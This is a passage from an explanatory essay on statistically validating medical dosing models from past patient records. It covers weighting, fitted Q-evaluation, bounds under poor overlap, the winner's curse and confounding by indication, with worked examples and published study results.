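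The team made a copy of each patient's record for each rule. They followed each copy until the recorded dose fell outside what its rule allowed, then dropped it. They weighted the remaining copies by the inverse of the chance that a patient would have kept to the rule for that long. The rules allow a range of doses at each step and a month's delay, so many more patients remain than if doses had to match exactly. After eight months, 35% of copies remained under the rule with a target of 95–115 g/L and 37% under the rule with a target of 105–125 g/L.

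In an earlier analysis of 8,131 patients, the team compared those two targets using four models of the doses clinicians chose. Three of them first predicted whether the patient received any darbepoetin and then predicted the dose. The remaining model treated zero and all the usual doses as 17 steps on a ladder. The table gives the death rate under the higher target divided by the rate under the lower one, so a figure below 1 favours the higher target:

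| Model of clinicians' doses | Largest weight | Ratio, all weights | Ratio, weights capped at the 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve for the logarithm of the dose | Over 9,999 | 0.09 | 0.92 |
| Same, with a spread that varies between patients | Over 9,999 | 0.05 | 0.93 |
| Same, plus a separate model for patients on very low or very high doses | 794 | 0.94 | 0.91 |
| Ladder of 17 doses | Over 9,999 | 0.22 | 0.99 |

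A ratio of 0.05 would mean that raising the haemoglobin target by 10 g/L prevents 95% of deaths, which is absurd. The extreme weights came mostly from patients whose previous dose was very low or very high, for whom the models predicted the next dose badly. The team preferred the third model because it had the smallest weights and capping them hardly changed its result.

The absurd results were easy to spot, but a poor dose model that gave a ratio of 0.75 would have looked like a plausible finding. The team recommended checking the distribution of weights and comparing results with and without a cap. Any study that evaluates a dosing rule by weighting should report both checks.

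Capping the weights made the four models agree much better, partly because a lower cap brings the weights closer to equal, and equal weights give the unadjusted result, here 0.87, whichever dose model is used. Birnie and colleagues had the same problem with a higher target of 125–145 g/L, which only 8% of the 8,628 patients in the newer analysis were still following after eight months. The uncapped estimate was too unstable to report. Compared with the lowest target, the ratio was 1.20 with weights capped at the 99th percentile, 1.11 at the 95th, 1.03 at the 90th, and 0.95 without any weighting. The confidence intervals all include 1, so the data are compatible with no difference, but how harmful the highest target looks depends on the cap.

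### Working backwards from the last dose

Fitted Q-evaluation extends the outcome model to repeated doses and doesn't use weights. Researchers write $Q(s, d)$ for the total reward a patient in state $s$ can expect from receiving dose $d$ now and following the rule from then on. They start with the last dose and fit a model that predicts the final reward from the state and the dose. For the dose before, they add the reward recorded after that dose to the model's prediction for the next state, assuming the patient then gets the rule's dose. They fit a new model to these totals and repeat the procedure back to the first dose:

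$$Q_k(s, d) \leftarrow r + \gamma\, Q_{k-1}\big(s', \pi(s')\big).$$

Here $r$ is the recorded reward, $s'$ is the next state and $\gamma$ is a number at or just below 1 that gives later rewards slightly less weight. The rule's estimated value is the prediction for each patient's starting state and the rule's first dose, averaged over patients.

Suppose a patient gets 5 units of insulin at ten o'clock, as the rule recommends, and her blood sugar is 110 mg/dL at eleven. The clinician then gives 3 units, but the rule would have given 1. If the rule allows only one dose at each step, importance sampling discards this patient. Fitted Q-evaluation uses her observed outcome between ten and eleven, then adds the predicted result of giving 1 unit at a blood sugar of 110, which it learns from other patients in that state. If few patients at 110 got 1 unit, that prediction is unreliable, and any error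 in it carries back into the model for ten o'clock.

Tang and Wiens (2021), in *Model Selection for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, compared these methods where the right answer was known. They used a simulator of sepsis patients in which three treatments could each be on or off, and scored survival as +1 and death as −1. They trained 96 treatment rules on 10,000 simulated patients and estimated each rule's value from another 10,000, repeating the whole experiment ten times. Then they compared the order of the estimates with the order of the true values, where a correlation of 1 means a perfect ranking:

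| Method | Rank correlation with true value |
|---|---|
| Fitted Q-evaluation | 0.89 |
| Weighted importance sampling | 0.74 |
| Running the rule in a simulator learned from the data | 0.66 |
| Doubly robust, combining importance sampling with fitted Q-evaluation | 0.64 |
| The learning program's own value estimates | Below 0.3 |

The doubly robust method ranked the rules less accurately than either of the two methods it combines. Its theoretical advantage doesn't guarantee good results when the weights are products of many ratios and the data are limited.

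These results show how well each method ranks rules, but a good ranking can come with poor estimates of value. The learned simulator gave nearly every rule a value close to zero but ranked them reasonably well. Importance sampling gave estimates across almost the whole range from −1 to 1, even for rules whose true value was positive. Ranking is enough for choosing which of several models to develop further, but claiming that a model would do better than clinicians requires an accurate estimate of its value.

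The test was also easier than one on real records would be, because the simulated patients received treatments at random, so every treatment was common in every kind of patient. Tang and Wiens found that choosing the best rule became slightly harder when most of the simulated patients received near-optimal treatment, which is closer to what happens in a good hospital.

Some clinical studies now report several methods side by side. *Removing Temporal Note Redundancy Improves Multimodal Reinforcement Learning for Medicine* (2026) uses a learned simulator, fitted Q-evaluation, weighted importance sampling and a doubly robust combination. This is good practice because a large disagreement between the methods is a warning. Agreement is weaker evidence, because all four use the same records and would share any bias from unmeasured confounding.

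### Why a rule looks better to the program that learned it

The learning program's own estimates did worst in the simulation because of a small difference in the formula. Q-learning, a common form of reinforcement learning, uses the highest predicted value among the possible next doses, $\max_{d'} Q(s', d')$, instead of the predicted value of the dose a fixed rule would give. Suppose five doses are each worth 6 points for a patient, and the predictions have random errors of about 1 point. The highest of the five predictions will be about 7.2 on average, which is 1.2 points too high. The estimate for the previous decision starts from that inflated number and adds its own error.

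Tan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *DeepEN*, explain that overestimating a dose's value is a worse problem when a program learns only from past records. A program that could try the dose would find that it worked less well than predicted, but one limited to records can't make that correction. The largest errors also tend to be for doses that clinicians rarely gave. *DeepEN* recommends calories, protein and water for intensive care patients. Clinicians used only 51 of the 64 possible combinations of levels, so the training method lowers the predicted value of combinations that appear rarely or never in the records.

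The inflation can be very large. Rhee (2026), in *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, used records of 44,894 Korean patients to train programs to choose among six drug strategies for preventing further strokes. Across about 450 training runs, the programs' own estimates were 5 to 131 times as large as those from fitted Q-evaluation.

Even fitted Q-evaluation was unreliable in Rhee's data. It estimated a small improvement over doctors' choices, which rose to 0.0101 (p = 0.0002) when the reward also penalised early deterioration. When Rhee subtracted the part of each patient's outcome that could be predicted from their condition on admission, such as stroke severity, the improvement fell to 0.0025 and was no longer statistically significant. A full point on the seven-level disability scale is worth 0.167, so even the larger estimate was only about 6% of a point.

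In theory, that subtraction should not change the difference between the two rules. A patient's condition on admission is the same whichever rule chooses the treatment, so subtracting its effect lowers the value of both rules equally. The difference shrank, which suggests that the fitted models had counted an effect of severity as an effect of treatment. But Rhee retrained the program for each version of the outcome, so part of the change may come from a different rule. The subtraction may also have removed some real benefit, though Rhee put that loss at no more than 27%, too little to explain the whole drop. The size of the effect may differ elsewhere, because the data come from a single registry in which patients' recorded condition hardly changed between the two treatment decisions. A study of repeated doses could easily include this check.

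### Choosing a winner inflates its score

The same inflation, known as the winner's curse, occurs whenever someone picks a rule because its estimated results look good. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin, 2026) examined 55 papers in the journal *Management Science* that reported gains from data-driven rules. All but two used an outcome model to estimate the gains.

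The practice was tested in a simulation of refugee resettlement, in which an algorithm assigns refugees to cities to increase the number who find work. The data were built so that no assignment could do better than chance. The gain estimated with the outcome model was still around 60%, similar to the gains of 22 to 75% in published studies.

One remedy is to learn the rule on half the data and evaluate it with a new outcome model fitted to the other half. This removes random errors, because the second model won't have the same ones, but not errors that both models share. In the morphine example, straight lines fitted to each half of the records would both rise past 10 mg, so the second would support the first's recommendation of 14 mg. Bastani and colleagues prove that flexible models such as random forests have a similar problem, because the settings that stop them from fitting noise also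 pull predictions in a consistent direction where data are scarce.

They recommend weighting on held-out data instead, which is sound when a trial assigned the treatments at random with known probabilities. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) adds the condition that researchers must not use the test outcomes to learn the rule. Health records don't come with known probabilities, so weighting replaces the outcome model's errors with those of the dose model, as in the darbepoetin study. For doses, I expect neither method to be reliable alone, and a doubly robust estimate on patients whose data weren't used to learn the rule is the better choice.

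The last condition is essential. *When Can You Trust Offline Evaluation of Equal-Cost Top-k Allocation?* (2026) measured the effect of evaluating a rule on the data used to learn it. Doubly robust estimates overstated the rule's value by 6.9% on one benchmark and 23.6% on another, but did not overstate it on two others. Fitting the outcome and dose models on separate parts of the data while keeping the same rule did not solve the problem and usually made it worse.

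Choosing the best of many trained versions has the same effect. Suppose a team trains 200 versions of a model, all exactly as good as the clinicians, and estimates survival under each with an independent random error of about 2 percentage points. The best version will seem to raise survival by about 5.5 points. Real versions resemble one another and teams test them on the same patients, so their errors are similar and the inflation is smaller, but it remains. It probably explains part of the lead that GLUCOSE, the insulin program, had over clinicians in its original hospital. A team can avoid this inflation by choosing the version on one set of patients and reporting its value on another, unused set.

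### Are the predicted outcomes right?

A model that recommends 10 mg may also predict the outcome at that dose, such as an 80% chance of waking comfortable. The accuracy of these predictions is a separate question from the value of the rule. For example, a model could predict a 70% chance of doing well on the low dose for each of the 200 patients. The average would be exactly right, and so would the estimated value of giving everyone the low dose, but the prediction would be too low for every mild patient and too high for every severe one.

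Ordinary accuracy tests compare predictions with outcomes at the administered doses. To estimate accuracy at the recommended doses, researchers can use the same weights as before, but average the squared prediction errors instead of the outcomes:

$$\widehat{MSE} = \frac{\sum_i w_i\big(Y_i - \hat\mu(\pi(X_i), X_i)\big)^2}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

The weight $w_i$ is the inverse of a patient's chance of receiving the recommended dose if they received it, and zero otherwise. For continuous doses, a kernel weight replaces $w_i$. For repeated doses, researchers can follow patients until they depart from the rule and weight those who remain, as in the darbepoetin study.

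The weights matter even for a perfect model. Suppose it correctly predicts that on the low dose, mild patients have a 90% chance of doing well and severe patients have a 50% chance. Its average squared error is 0.09 for mild patients and 0.25 for severe ones, because outcomes vary more when the chance is 50%. Among the patients who received the low dose, 80% were mild, so the unweighted error is 0.12. Half of all patients are severe, so the error would be 0.17 if everyone received the low dose, and the weighted formula gives this value. The same weights can be used to test calibration, which is whether about 80% of the patients with a predicted chance of 80% do well.

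Accurate predictions at the recommended dose don't show that it was the right dose, because that also depends on what would have happened at other doses. Schwab, Linhardt and colleagues (2019), in *Learning Counterfactual Representations for Estimating Individual Dose-Response Curves*, define one measure for prediction accuracy and another for the choice of dose. The first is the average squared error over a patient's whole dose-response curve. The second is the loss from using the dose the model predicts is best instead of the actual best dose. They point out that a model can do well on the first and badly on the second if it is accurate everywhere except near the best dose.

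Neither measure can be calculated from real records, because both need the true curve. To choose between models, Schwab and colleagues replace a patient's missing outcome at each dose with the recorded outcome of the most similar patient who received about that dose. For our patient at 10 mg, the match would be another man of about 80 kg who had his gallbladder out and received about 10 mg. His pain score was actually observed, but it is noisy, and the comparison may be confounded by indication.

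## What can be said when no similar patient received the recommended dose?

The most similar patient who received about 10 mg may still be very different. If hospitals never give more than 5 mg of morphine to patients like an 85-year-old man with failing kidneys, his closest match might be a 70-year-old man with healthy kidneys, who clears the drug's active by-products much faster. The younger man's comfortable recovery is poor evidence of how the older man would respond to 10 mg. Every method in the previous section would still produce an estimate, often without any warning that the match is poor.

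Koo, Stuart and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Effects of Modified Treatment Policies under Positivity Violations*, distinguish two kinds of overlap violation. If patients of a certain kind never get a dose, the violation is structural, and more records from the same hospitals won't help. If a few of them get it, the violation is practical, and an estimate exists but depends on a handful of people. Koo and colleagues also note that adjusting for more characteristics makes it more believable that no confounder is missing but makes overlap less likely, because fewer patients are alike in every respect.

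### What each method does with the missing patients

Take the 200 invented patients again, half with mild disease and half with severe disease, and the rule that gives everyone the low dose. As before, 80 mild patients received the low dose and 72 of them did well. This time, all 100 severe patients received the high dose, and 50 did well. Nobody knows how severe patients would do on the low dose, so the rule's true value could be anywhere from 45%, if none of them did well, to 95%, if all did. The usual methods give these answers:

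| Method | Estimated share who do well | Implied result for severe patients on the low dose |
|---|---|---|
| Weighting, divided by the number of patients | 45% | None do well |
| Weighting, divided by the total weight | 90% | They do as well as mild patients |
| Outcome model that assumes the dose has the same effect on everyone | 70% | They do as well as on the high dose |
| Doubly robust, with the same outcome model | 70% | They do as well as on the high dose |

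Weighting uses only the 80 mild patients on the low dose, each with a weight of 1.25. Their weighted successes add up to 90, so the estimated success rate is 45% if the researcher divides by all 200 patients and 90% if they divide by the total weight of 100. A severe patient on the low dose would in theory have an infinite weight, but there are none, so every severe patient has a weight of zero.

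With no severe patients on the low dose, the doubly robust estimate has no observed outcomes to correct the outcome model with, so for that group it equals the model's prediction. Khan, Saveski and Ugander (2023), in *Off-policy evaluation beyond overlap*, describe the assumption behind such predictions as strong and impossible to verify, because the model has to be right about treatments it has no data on.

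The total weight shows the gap, because weights that represented all 200 patients would add up to about 200, and these add up to 100. The gap doesn't show in the effective sample size, which is 80 because the 80 patients have equal weights, and which seems adequate.

Now suppose one severe patient did get the low dose. He gets a weight of 100 in the estimate, which brings the total weight back to 200. The estimate is 95% if he did well and 45% if he did badly, and the effective sample size falls to about 4. Researchers therefore need to check the total weight to find groups with no data, and the effective sample size to find groups with hardly any.

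### Two programs with almost no comparable patients

Effective sample sizes this small occur in published studies. Dexmedetomidine is a sedative that may help prevent delirium, a state of acute confusion common in intensive care. Lee, Chung and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement learning model for optimizing dexmedetomidine dosing to prevent delirium*, trained a program to choose a dose every six hours, using 2,531 intensive care stays in Seoul. A stay without delirium earned 1 point and delirium cost 1 point. They estimated the value of three dosing rules in two ways:

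| Dosing rule | Fitted Q-evaluation | Weighted importance sampling |
|---|---|---|
| The program | 0.390 | −0.475 |
| Clinicians | −0.051 | 0.283 |
| Random doses | 0.137 | −0.111 |

The two methods disagree about whether the program is better than the clinicians. The weighted estimate for the program is almost useless, because it had an effective sample size of 3.33 stays and a 95% confidence interval from −3.2 to 1.2. Fitted Q-evaluation gave a much narrower interval, from 0.361 to 0.420, but it also rated random doses above the clinicians' doses, which is hard to believe.

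The clinicians' row gives a further reason to doubt fitted Q-evaluation. Estimating the value of the clinicians' doses requires no counterfactual outcomes, since the records show what happened to their patients. Of the 2,531 stays, 1,721 were free of delirium and 810 were not, which averages to 0.36 before later rewards are discounted. The weighted estimate of 0.283 is consistent with that average, but the fitted Q-evaluation estimate of −0.051 is not. When the team split the stays into five test sets, the weighted estimate for clinicians stayed between 0.27 and 0.29, while fitted Q-evaluation ranged from −0.57 to 0.44. An outcome model that can't reproduce the results of the doses patients received is a poor guide to other doses. Its narrow confidence interval reflects variation between patients and leaves out most of the model's error.

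On 274 stays at a hospital in Salzburg, both methods favoured the program, but the weighted estimate had an effective sample size of 8. Lee and colleagues concluded that these numbers were too small to evaluate the program with reasonable certainty, and called for larger datasets. The Seoul records yielded about one effective stay per 760, so at that rate an effective sample size of 100 would take about 76,000 stays. Records from clinicians who already use lower doses would help more, because the program's average dose was about half to three-fifths of what the Seoul clinicians gave.

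The same difficulty affects the sepsis program in *Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Pei, Bo and colleagues, 2026), which uses a language model trained to imitate clinicians' doses of fluid and vasopressors. Every four hours the language model proposes eight candidate treatments, and a separate model of long-term outcomes picks one. With survival scored as +1 and death as −1, the doubly robust estimate on 500 held-out patients from the Boston database was 0.881 for the program and 0.667 for clinicians. The 95% confidence interval for the difference ran from 0.091 to 0.300, so the program appears clearly better.

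The effective sample size was 1.9 out of 500, and one patient had two-thirds of the total weight. The outcome model alone estimated 0.685 for the program, so the correction that raised the estimate to 0.881 came from about two patients. Agreement between the two methods means little here because the doubly robust estimate starts from the same outcome model's predictions, although Pei and colleagues regard such agreement as more informative than either method alone.

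The size of the estimate is also suspicious. The reward shrinks by 1% for each four-hour step, and patients had about ten steps on average, so the average reward would be only about 0.92 if everyone survived. A value of 0.881 would mean that roughly 2% of patients die, but 15% of these patients actually died. A version of the program with a looser rule for picking candidates scored 1.02, which is higher than the score would be if every patient lived, and random treatment scored −1.50, which is lower than if every patient died.

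Pei and colleagues published these diagnostics and warned that the estimates are imprecise. They also found that a simpler program trained only to imitate clinicians had an effective sample size of 2.5. A very low effective sample size therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a program recommends unusual treatments.

### Bounds instead of a single number

Data that can't determine a rule's value may still limit its range. Khan and colleagues split the value into a part that can be estimated from the records and a part that can't, then calculate the second part using the worst and best possible outcomes. Suppose the outcome is a score from 0 to 1, and for 80% of patients, enough similar patients received the recommended dose. If the average estimated outcome for that 80% is 0.70, they contribute 0.8 × 0.70 = 0.56. The other 20% contribute between 0 and 0.20, so the rule's value lies between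 0.56 and 0.76.

If current practice averages 0.70, this interval can't show whether the rule is better or worse. The covered patients would have to average more than 0.875 for the rule to be certain to beat current practice. The interval is always as wide as the uncovered share of patients times the range of the outcome, so collecting more of the same records doesn't narrow it. Sampling error and any confounding among the covered patients would add further uncertainty.

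Narrower bounds require an assumption about how fast outcomes can change. Koo and colleagues limit how much the average outcome can differ between nearby doses and nearby kinds of patient, and work outwards from the closest point with good data. Suppose the recommended dose for the uncovered 20% is 2 mg above the highest dose with enough data, where patients like them averaged 0.65. The rule's value then depends on how much one milligram can change the average outcome:

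| Largest change per mg | Outcome for the uncovered 20% | Value of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.61 to 0.69 | 0.682 to 0.698 |
| 0.05 | 0.55 to 0.75 | 0.67 to 0.71 |
| 0.10 | 0.45 to 0.85 | 0.65 to 0.73 |
| No limit | 0 to 1 | 0.56 to 0.76 |

The upper end of the interval reaches 0.70 when the limit is 0.025 per mg, so the rule is worse than current practice unless each extra milligram can improve the outcome by more than 0.025. Pharmacologists can debate that claim, but would have little to say about an outcome model's prediction of 0.72.

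The records can't confirm an assumed limit on how steeply outcomes change with dose. Koo and colleagues suggest starting from the steepest changes seen in the data and then repeating the analysis with larger values. For opioids, even the steepest observed change may be too small, because slowed breathing is rare at ordinary doses and can quickly become common above them. A risk curve that is nearly flat up to 10 mg may be steep at 14 mg.

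Koo and colleagues show how much bounds can change a conclusion, using data on 259 women in an agricultural valley in California. They asked how the women's risk of high blood pressure would change if their exposure to one class of pesticide, neonicotinoids, fell by up to 20% while their exposure to six other classes stayed the same. Farms tend to use several pesticides together, so hardly any women had experienced the resulting combinations. At a 5% reduction, a quarter of the women's new combinations were outside the data, and at 20%, nearly half were. A standard doubly robust analysis found a lower risk at all reductions of 8% or more. Koo and colleagues then bounded the effect for the combinations outside the data, allowing the risk to change by up to 15 percentage points for a one-standard-deviation change in an exposure. With these bounds, the interval was compatible with no effect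 at all reductions of 12% or more. When all seven exposures fell together, at least 97% of the combinations stayed inside the data and the two analyses agreed.

Perhaps no patient received extra morphine along with a nerve block and a full dose of another painkiller, even if each dose is ordinary by itself. Checking overlap one drug at a time would miss this gap.

### Random treatment worth 0.78 or 0.01

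For repeated treatments, the gaps can be large enough to decide the result. *Which Comparisons Can a Clinical Offline RL Benchmark Support?* (Alif, Mustari and Afrin, 2026) examines ICU-Sepsis, a benchmark that other researchers built from the Boston intensive care records to compare treatment programs. The benchmark sorts patients into 713 states and allows 25 combinations of fluid and vasopressor levels in each. For every state and treatment, it needs the probabilities of the patient's next state.

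The benchmark estimates a treatment's transition probabilities from the records only when they contain more than 20 examples of that treatment in the patient's state. This covers 2,238 of the 17,825 pairs of state and treatment, or about one in eight. For the rest, the probabilities are assumed. By default, the benchmark gives a rarely recorded treatment the average of the probabilities for the well-recorded treatments in the same state. The software can instead assume that the treatment leads directly to death.

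The choice between the two options greatly changes the value of a treatment rule, which here is the share of patients who survive. Under the averaging option, random treatment has a value of 0.780, almost the same as the clinicians' 0.782. Under the death option, random treatment has a value of 0.008 and the clinicians' treatment 0.416.

Alif and colleagues proved that the death option gives a lower bound on a rule's value, since no outcome is worse than death. The averaging option gives an upper bound if rarely logged treatments have no hidden benefit. This condition means that giving such a treatment once, and then continuing with the rule, is no better than giving the average well-logged treatment. Without that condition, the upper bound comes from assuming that every patient who gets a rarely logged treatment survives. Some of their results were:

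| Treatment rule | Chance of at least one rarely logged treatment | Lower bound | Upper bound, no hidden benefit | Upper bound, no assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best rule that uses only well-logged treatments | 0% | 0.875 | 0.875 | 0.875 |
| A learned program, restricted to well-logged treatments | 0% | 0.803 | 0.803 | 0.803 |
| The same learning method, unrestricted | 13% | 0.705 | 0.802 | 0.838 |
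| Clinicians | 48% | 0.416 | 0.782 | 0.892 |
| Random treatment | 99% | 0.008 | 0.780 | 0.997 |

One rule is certain to beat another if its lower bound is above the other's upper bound. The best rule in the table beats the clinicians if there is no hidden benefit, because 0.875 is above 0.782. Without that assumption, it isn't certain to beat them, because the clinicians' value could be as high as 0.892. Nor is any other rule that Alif and colleagues examined certain to beat either the clinicians or random treatment.

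The clinicians' interval is wide partly because of the benchmark. Nearly half of the clinicians' patients get at least one rarely logged treatment, and the benchmark drops what the records contain about them. A researcher with the original records could count how many of the clinicians' patients survived, but no such count exists for a new program.

Alif and colleagues then compared rules produced by 20 learning methods on each of 50 simulated datasets. Among the pairs in which at least one rule used rarely logged treatments, they could settle the comparison in 6.6% without assuming anything about those treatments. Assuming no hidden benefit raised this to 46.3%, but allowing a tenth of the largest possible hidden benefit lowered it to 24.9%. For the unrestricted program in the table, that tenth is 0.4 percentage points of survival.

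The assumption that an avoided treatment has no hidden benefit is safe if clinicians avoided it because it harms patients like these. If they avoided it because of habit, cost or an outdated protocol, it may be better than the usual treatments. Dosing models are often built to find such treatments, so it would be odd to assume that none exist. However, the test requires this assumption only for the losing rule. The winning rule has to win even if all its rarely logged treatments are fatal, so a model that recommends many unusual doses can hardly ever pass.

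Alif and colleagues tested the method in a sepsis simulator with known probabilities, where all 152,237 comparisons it settled were correct, including 41,907 that relied on the assumption. In artificial problems they designed to contain a hidden benefit, 2,342 of the 3,459 comparisons that relied on the assumption were wrong, as one would expect.

These checks used exact probabilities for the well-logged treatments. When Alif and colleagues estimated these probabilities from simulated hospital stays, as a real benchmark must, about one in ten settled comparisons was wrong. Most of these errors involved rules that used only well-logged treatments, so they came from ordinary estimation error. Intervals wide enough to guarantee that they covered this error spanned at least 94% of the possible range, so they settled no comparisons. In one version of the sepsis simulator, hiding whether patients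 had diabetes raised the share of wrong comparisons from 7.5% to 43.7%. The intervals account only for treatments missing from the records, not for missing facts about patients.

### Recommending only doses with enough data

When the bounds are too wide to be useful, researchers can restrict the rule to doses that the records can test. In *Reliable Off-Policy Learning for Dosage Combinations*, Schweisthal, Frauen and colleagues (2023) have a program search for the best combination of doses only among those that similar patients received often enough. They estimate the density of dose combinations given a patient's characteristics, and set the minimum density so that 95% of the doses in the training data exceed it.

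They tested it on the characteristics of 5,476 ventilated patients and 9,659 cancer patients, with simulated doses and outcomes so that the best doses were known. They measured regret, the amount by which a rule's average outcome falls short of the best possible:

| Rule | Ventilator settings | Chemotherapy doses |
|---|---|---|
| Doses in the simulated records | 1.21 | 1.06 |
| Learned program, unrestricted | 2.81 | 2.52 |
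| Same program, restricted to doses with enough data | 0.04 | 0.03 |

The unrestricted program did more than twice as badly as the doses in the records, because it chose doses for which the outcome model had little data and wrongly predicted good results. The restriction removed almost all of that loss. But with a poorer outcome model, a simpler neural network, the restricted program still had a regret of 1.78 on the chemotherapy data, worse than the recorded doses.

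The simulation favored the restricted program because very good doses lay inside its limits. Regret is measured against the best possible doses, including those outside the data, so the program could not otherwise have come within 0.04 of the best. In a hospital where everybody underdoses, the best dose may lie outside the limits, and a restricted model would then raise doses only to the top of the usual range.

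The other drawback is that the restriction changes the rule being tested. If a model recommends 14 mg and the hospital's protocol stops at 10 mg, a team can validate a version that never recommends more than 10 mg. The result doesn't apply to the 14 mg recommendation, so the software that clinicians use has to include the same limit. A high density means that enough patients received a dose for researchers to estimate its effect, not that the dose is safe.

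Excluding the patients without enough data while keeping the rule the same has a similar drawback, because the estimate then describes only the remaining patients. Koo and colleagues note that this is often criticized as "moving the goalposts". In their simulations, 95% confidence intervals from such an analysis contained the effect in the remaining patients 91% to 97% of the time, about as often as they should. They contained the effect in the whole population only 37% of the time with 500 patients, and this fell to 5% with 5,000 because the additional data narrowed the intervals around the effect in the remaining patients.

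### Leaving some decisions to the clinician

Instead of capping its recommendation, a model can defer to the clinician. The rule then follows the clinician's choice, so those decisions don't change a patient's weight in the analysis, and the records contain their outcomes.

*Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea* (Lee, Tang and colleagues, 2025) used deferral in a program for loop diuretics, drugs that make the body shed excess fluid. Each day, the program decides whether a hospital patient who needed oxygen should get a loop diuretic, but it doesn't choose the dose. The team sorted patients into 60 states using records from 2015 to 2018, and tested the program on 6,805 hospital stays from 2019.

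The final program deferred to clinicians in 36 of the 60 states. In 22 others it recommended what most clinicians already did, and in the remaining two it always recommended the drug, which clinicians gave about a third of the time. The effective sample size was 3,168, nearly half of the stays. Without deferral, every candidate program had an effective sample size below 10% of the validation patients.

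The program deferred to clinicians in states where the choice of treatment seemed to make little difference to survival, partly to avoid bothering them with unimportant advice. It did not defer because data were missing, though another part of its training discouraged treatments that clinicians rarely chose. A team worried mainly about overlap could instead have its program defer whenever too few similar patients received the recommended dose.

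Estimated mortality was 6.2% under clinicians and 5.7% under the program, and the confidence interval for the difference just included zero. Nearly all of the gain came from the 2,152 stays that passed through either of the two states where the program's recommendation differed from what most clinicians did. In those stays, estimated mortality was 3.8% under clinicians and 2.2% under the program. It would be remarkable if using a common drug more often cut deaths by two-fifths, and confounding by indication could explain the difference even with good overlap.

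Deferral makes a model less useful where clinicians may need it most. A morphine model that defers whenever data are scarce would make no recommendation for an 85-year-old man with failing kidneys. A fair report of such a model gives the share of patients for whom it made a recommendation, along with the results. The estimated value also depends on clinicians handling the remaining cases as they did in the records, and their practice may change after a few years of working with the model.

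### Testing a small step from the usual dose

Researchers can ask what would happen if every patient got slightly more or less than they actually did, which is easier to answer than what would happen if every patient got the model's dose. Statisticians call a rule that shifts doses this way a modified treatment policy, because it starts from the dose the patient received. *Studying continuous, time-varying, and/or complex exposures using longitudinal modified treatment policies* (2023) describes shifts by a fixed amount, such as shortening long operations by 15 minutes, and shifts by a proportion. Adding 10% to every morphine dose would take our patient from 6 to 6.6 mg, a dose that many similar men received.

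The shift can still push the highest doses beyond the range in the data. *Non-parametric causal effects based on longitudinal modified treatment policies* (2020) applies the shift only when it is feasible for a patient with that history. *Proximal Causal Inference for Modified Treatment Policies* (2025) compares two solutions. The first keeps the fixed shift and excludes patients whose doses are near the upper limit, which is simple, but the result then applies only to the remaining patients. The second includes every patient and makes the shift smaller as doses approach the limit.

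Adding 10% to everyone's dose reveals little about a dosing model, because the change doesn't depend on the model's recommendations. Researchers could instead move each dose a tenth of the way towards the model's recommendation. Our patient would get 6.4 mg, and a patient for whom the model recommends a lower dose would get slightly less. If outcomes improve, the model's recommendations are probably in the right direction. But moving all the way to the recommended doses might not give ten times the improvement, because pain relief levels off and side effects grow as the dose rises.

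Pei and colleagues did something similar at a second hospital, in Beijing, with 571 patients. They mixed the sepsis program's choices with the clinicians', giving the program the largest share that kept the effective sample size in a validation group at 10% or more and each patient's weight at no more than about a tenth of the total. The program's estimated advantage was 0.058, with an interval from −0.043 to 0.172. Random treatment, mixed in the same way, scored 0.330, exactly the same as the clinicians. The mixture was so close to ordinary practice that the test could hardly have distinguished a good program from a useless one.

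### When extrapolation is reasonable

Sometimes a team has good reasons to estimate the outcome of a dose slightly beyond the data. The best case is when other evidence has established the relationship involved. For example, vancomycin's blood level rises in proportion to the dose, so a hospital that has never given 1,300 mg a day can still predict the level from its results at 1,000 mg, without fitting a curve to its own patients.

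Knowing the direction of an effect can help even if its size is uncertain. Koo and colleagues propose combining this knowledge with a limit on how fast outcomes change. If more morphine never makes pain worse, the bounds on pain at a higher dose extend in only one direction, which halves their width. This doesn't apply to a score that combines pain and side effects, because one improves while the other gets worse.

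Estimates also become less reliable as the recommended dose gets further from the doses patients received. If there are many patients at every dose up to 10 mg and the outcome changes smoothly throughout, an estimate at 10.5 mg is hardly riskier than one at 10 mg, but an estimate at 14 mg depends mostly on the shape the researcher chose for the curve. Schweisthal and colleagues consider smooth dose-response curves a reasonable assumption in medicine, but warn that their method may not suit curves with sudden steps. A sensible check is to fit several curves that match the observed doses about equally well, and to stop extrapolating at the dose where their predictions start to differ by an amount that would matter to a patient.

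Extrapolation is a bad idea for the 85-year-old man because 10 mg is double the highest dose that anyone like him received, and the feared harm can rise steeply with dose. Evidence about 10 mg would have to come from new patients like him, who would start a little above 5 mg and be closely monitored.

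## Which biases of ordinary prescribing pass into the validation?

Nobody like the 85-year-old had received 10 mg of morphine. For the 80 kg man who had his gallbladder out, the records contain many similar patients who received that dose, but they weren't given it at random. Anaesthetists had reasons for choosing 10 mg, nurses checked some patients' pain more often than others', and hospitals gave some groups less pain relief. A validation that uses these records inherits these biases.

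### Patients get their dose for a reason

Confounding by indication can bias an estimate in either direction. It makes high doses of vasopressor look harmful, because the sickest patients get the most. Anaesthetists give less morphine to frail patients, which makes high doses look safe, and more to patients they expect to be in severe pain, which makes high doses look ineffective. A team can't tell from the records alone which habit has the larger effect, so it can't assume that its estimate errs on the cautious side.

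Adjustment often removes only part of the bias. *Association of Intraoperative Opioid Administration With Postoperative Pain and Opioid Use* weighted 61,249 surgical patients so that their doses would be unrelated to their recorded characteristics. It then predicted that giving every patient an extra 500 µg of the opioid hydromorphone during surgery would lower the worst pain score in the recovery room by 0.08 points but raise the worst score over the whole hospital stay by 0.24. Tolerance to the drug might explain a little of that rise, but a simpler explanation is that anaesthetists choose hydromorphone for operations that hurt for days.

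The study's figures support the simpler explanation. Weighting reduced the correlation between hydromorphone and staying in hospital overnight or longer only from 0.17 to 0.13. For fentanyl, it reduced the strongest correlation with body mass index from −0.25 to −0.05. Any study that adjusts for patients' characteristics can report these correlations, and readers should look for characteristics that remain correlated with dose after adjustment.

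That check covers only recorded variables. To look for unrecorded differences between the groups, researchers can test an outcome that the dose couldn't have affected, such as the pain score on the morning before surgery. If patients who received the recommended dose already had less pain that morning, the groups differed before treatment.

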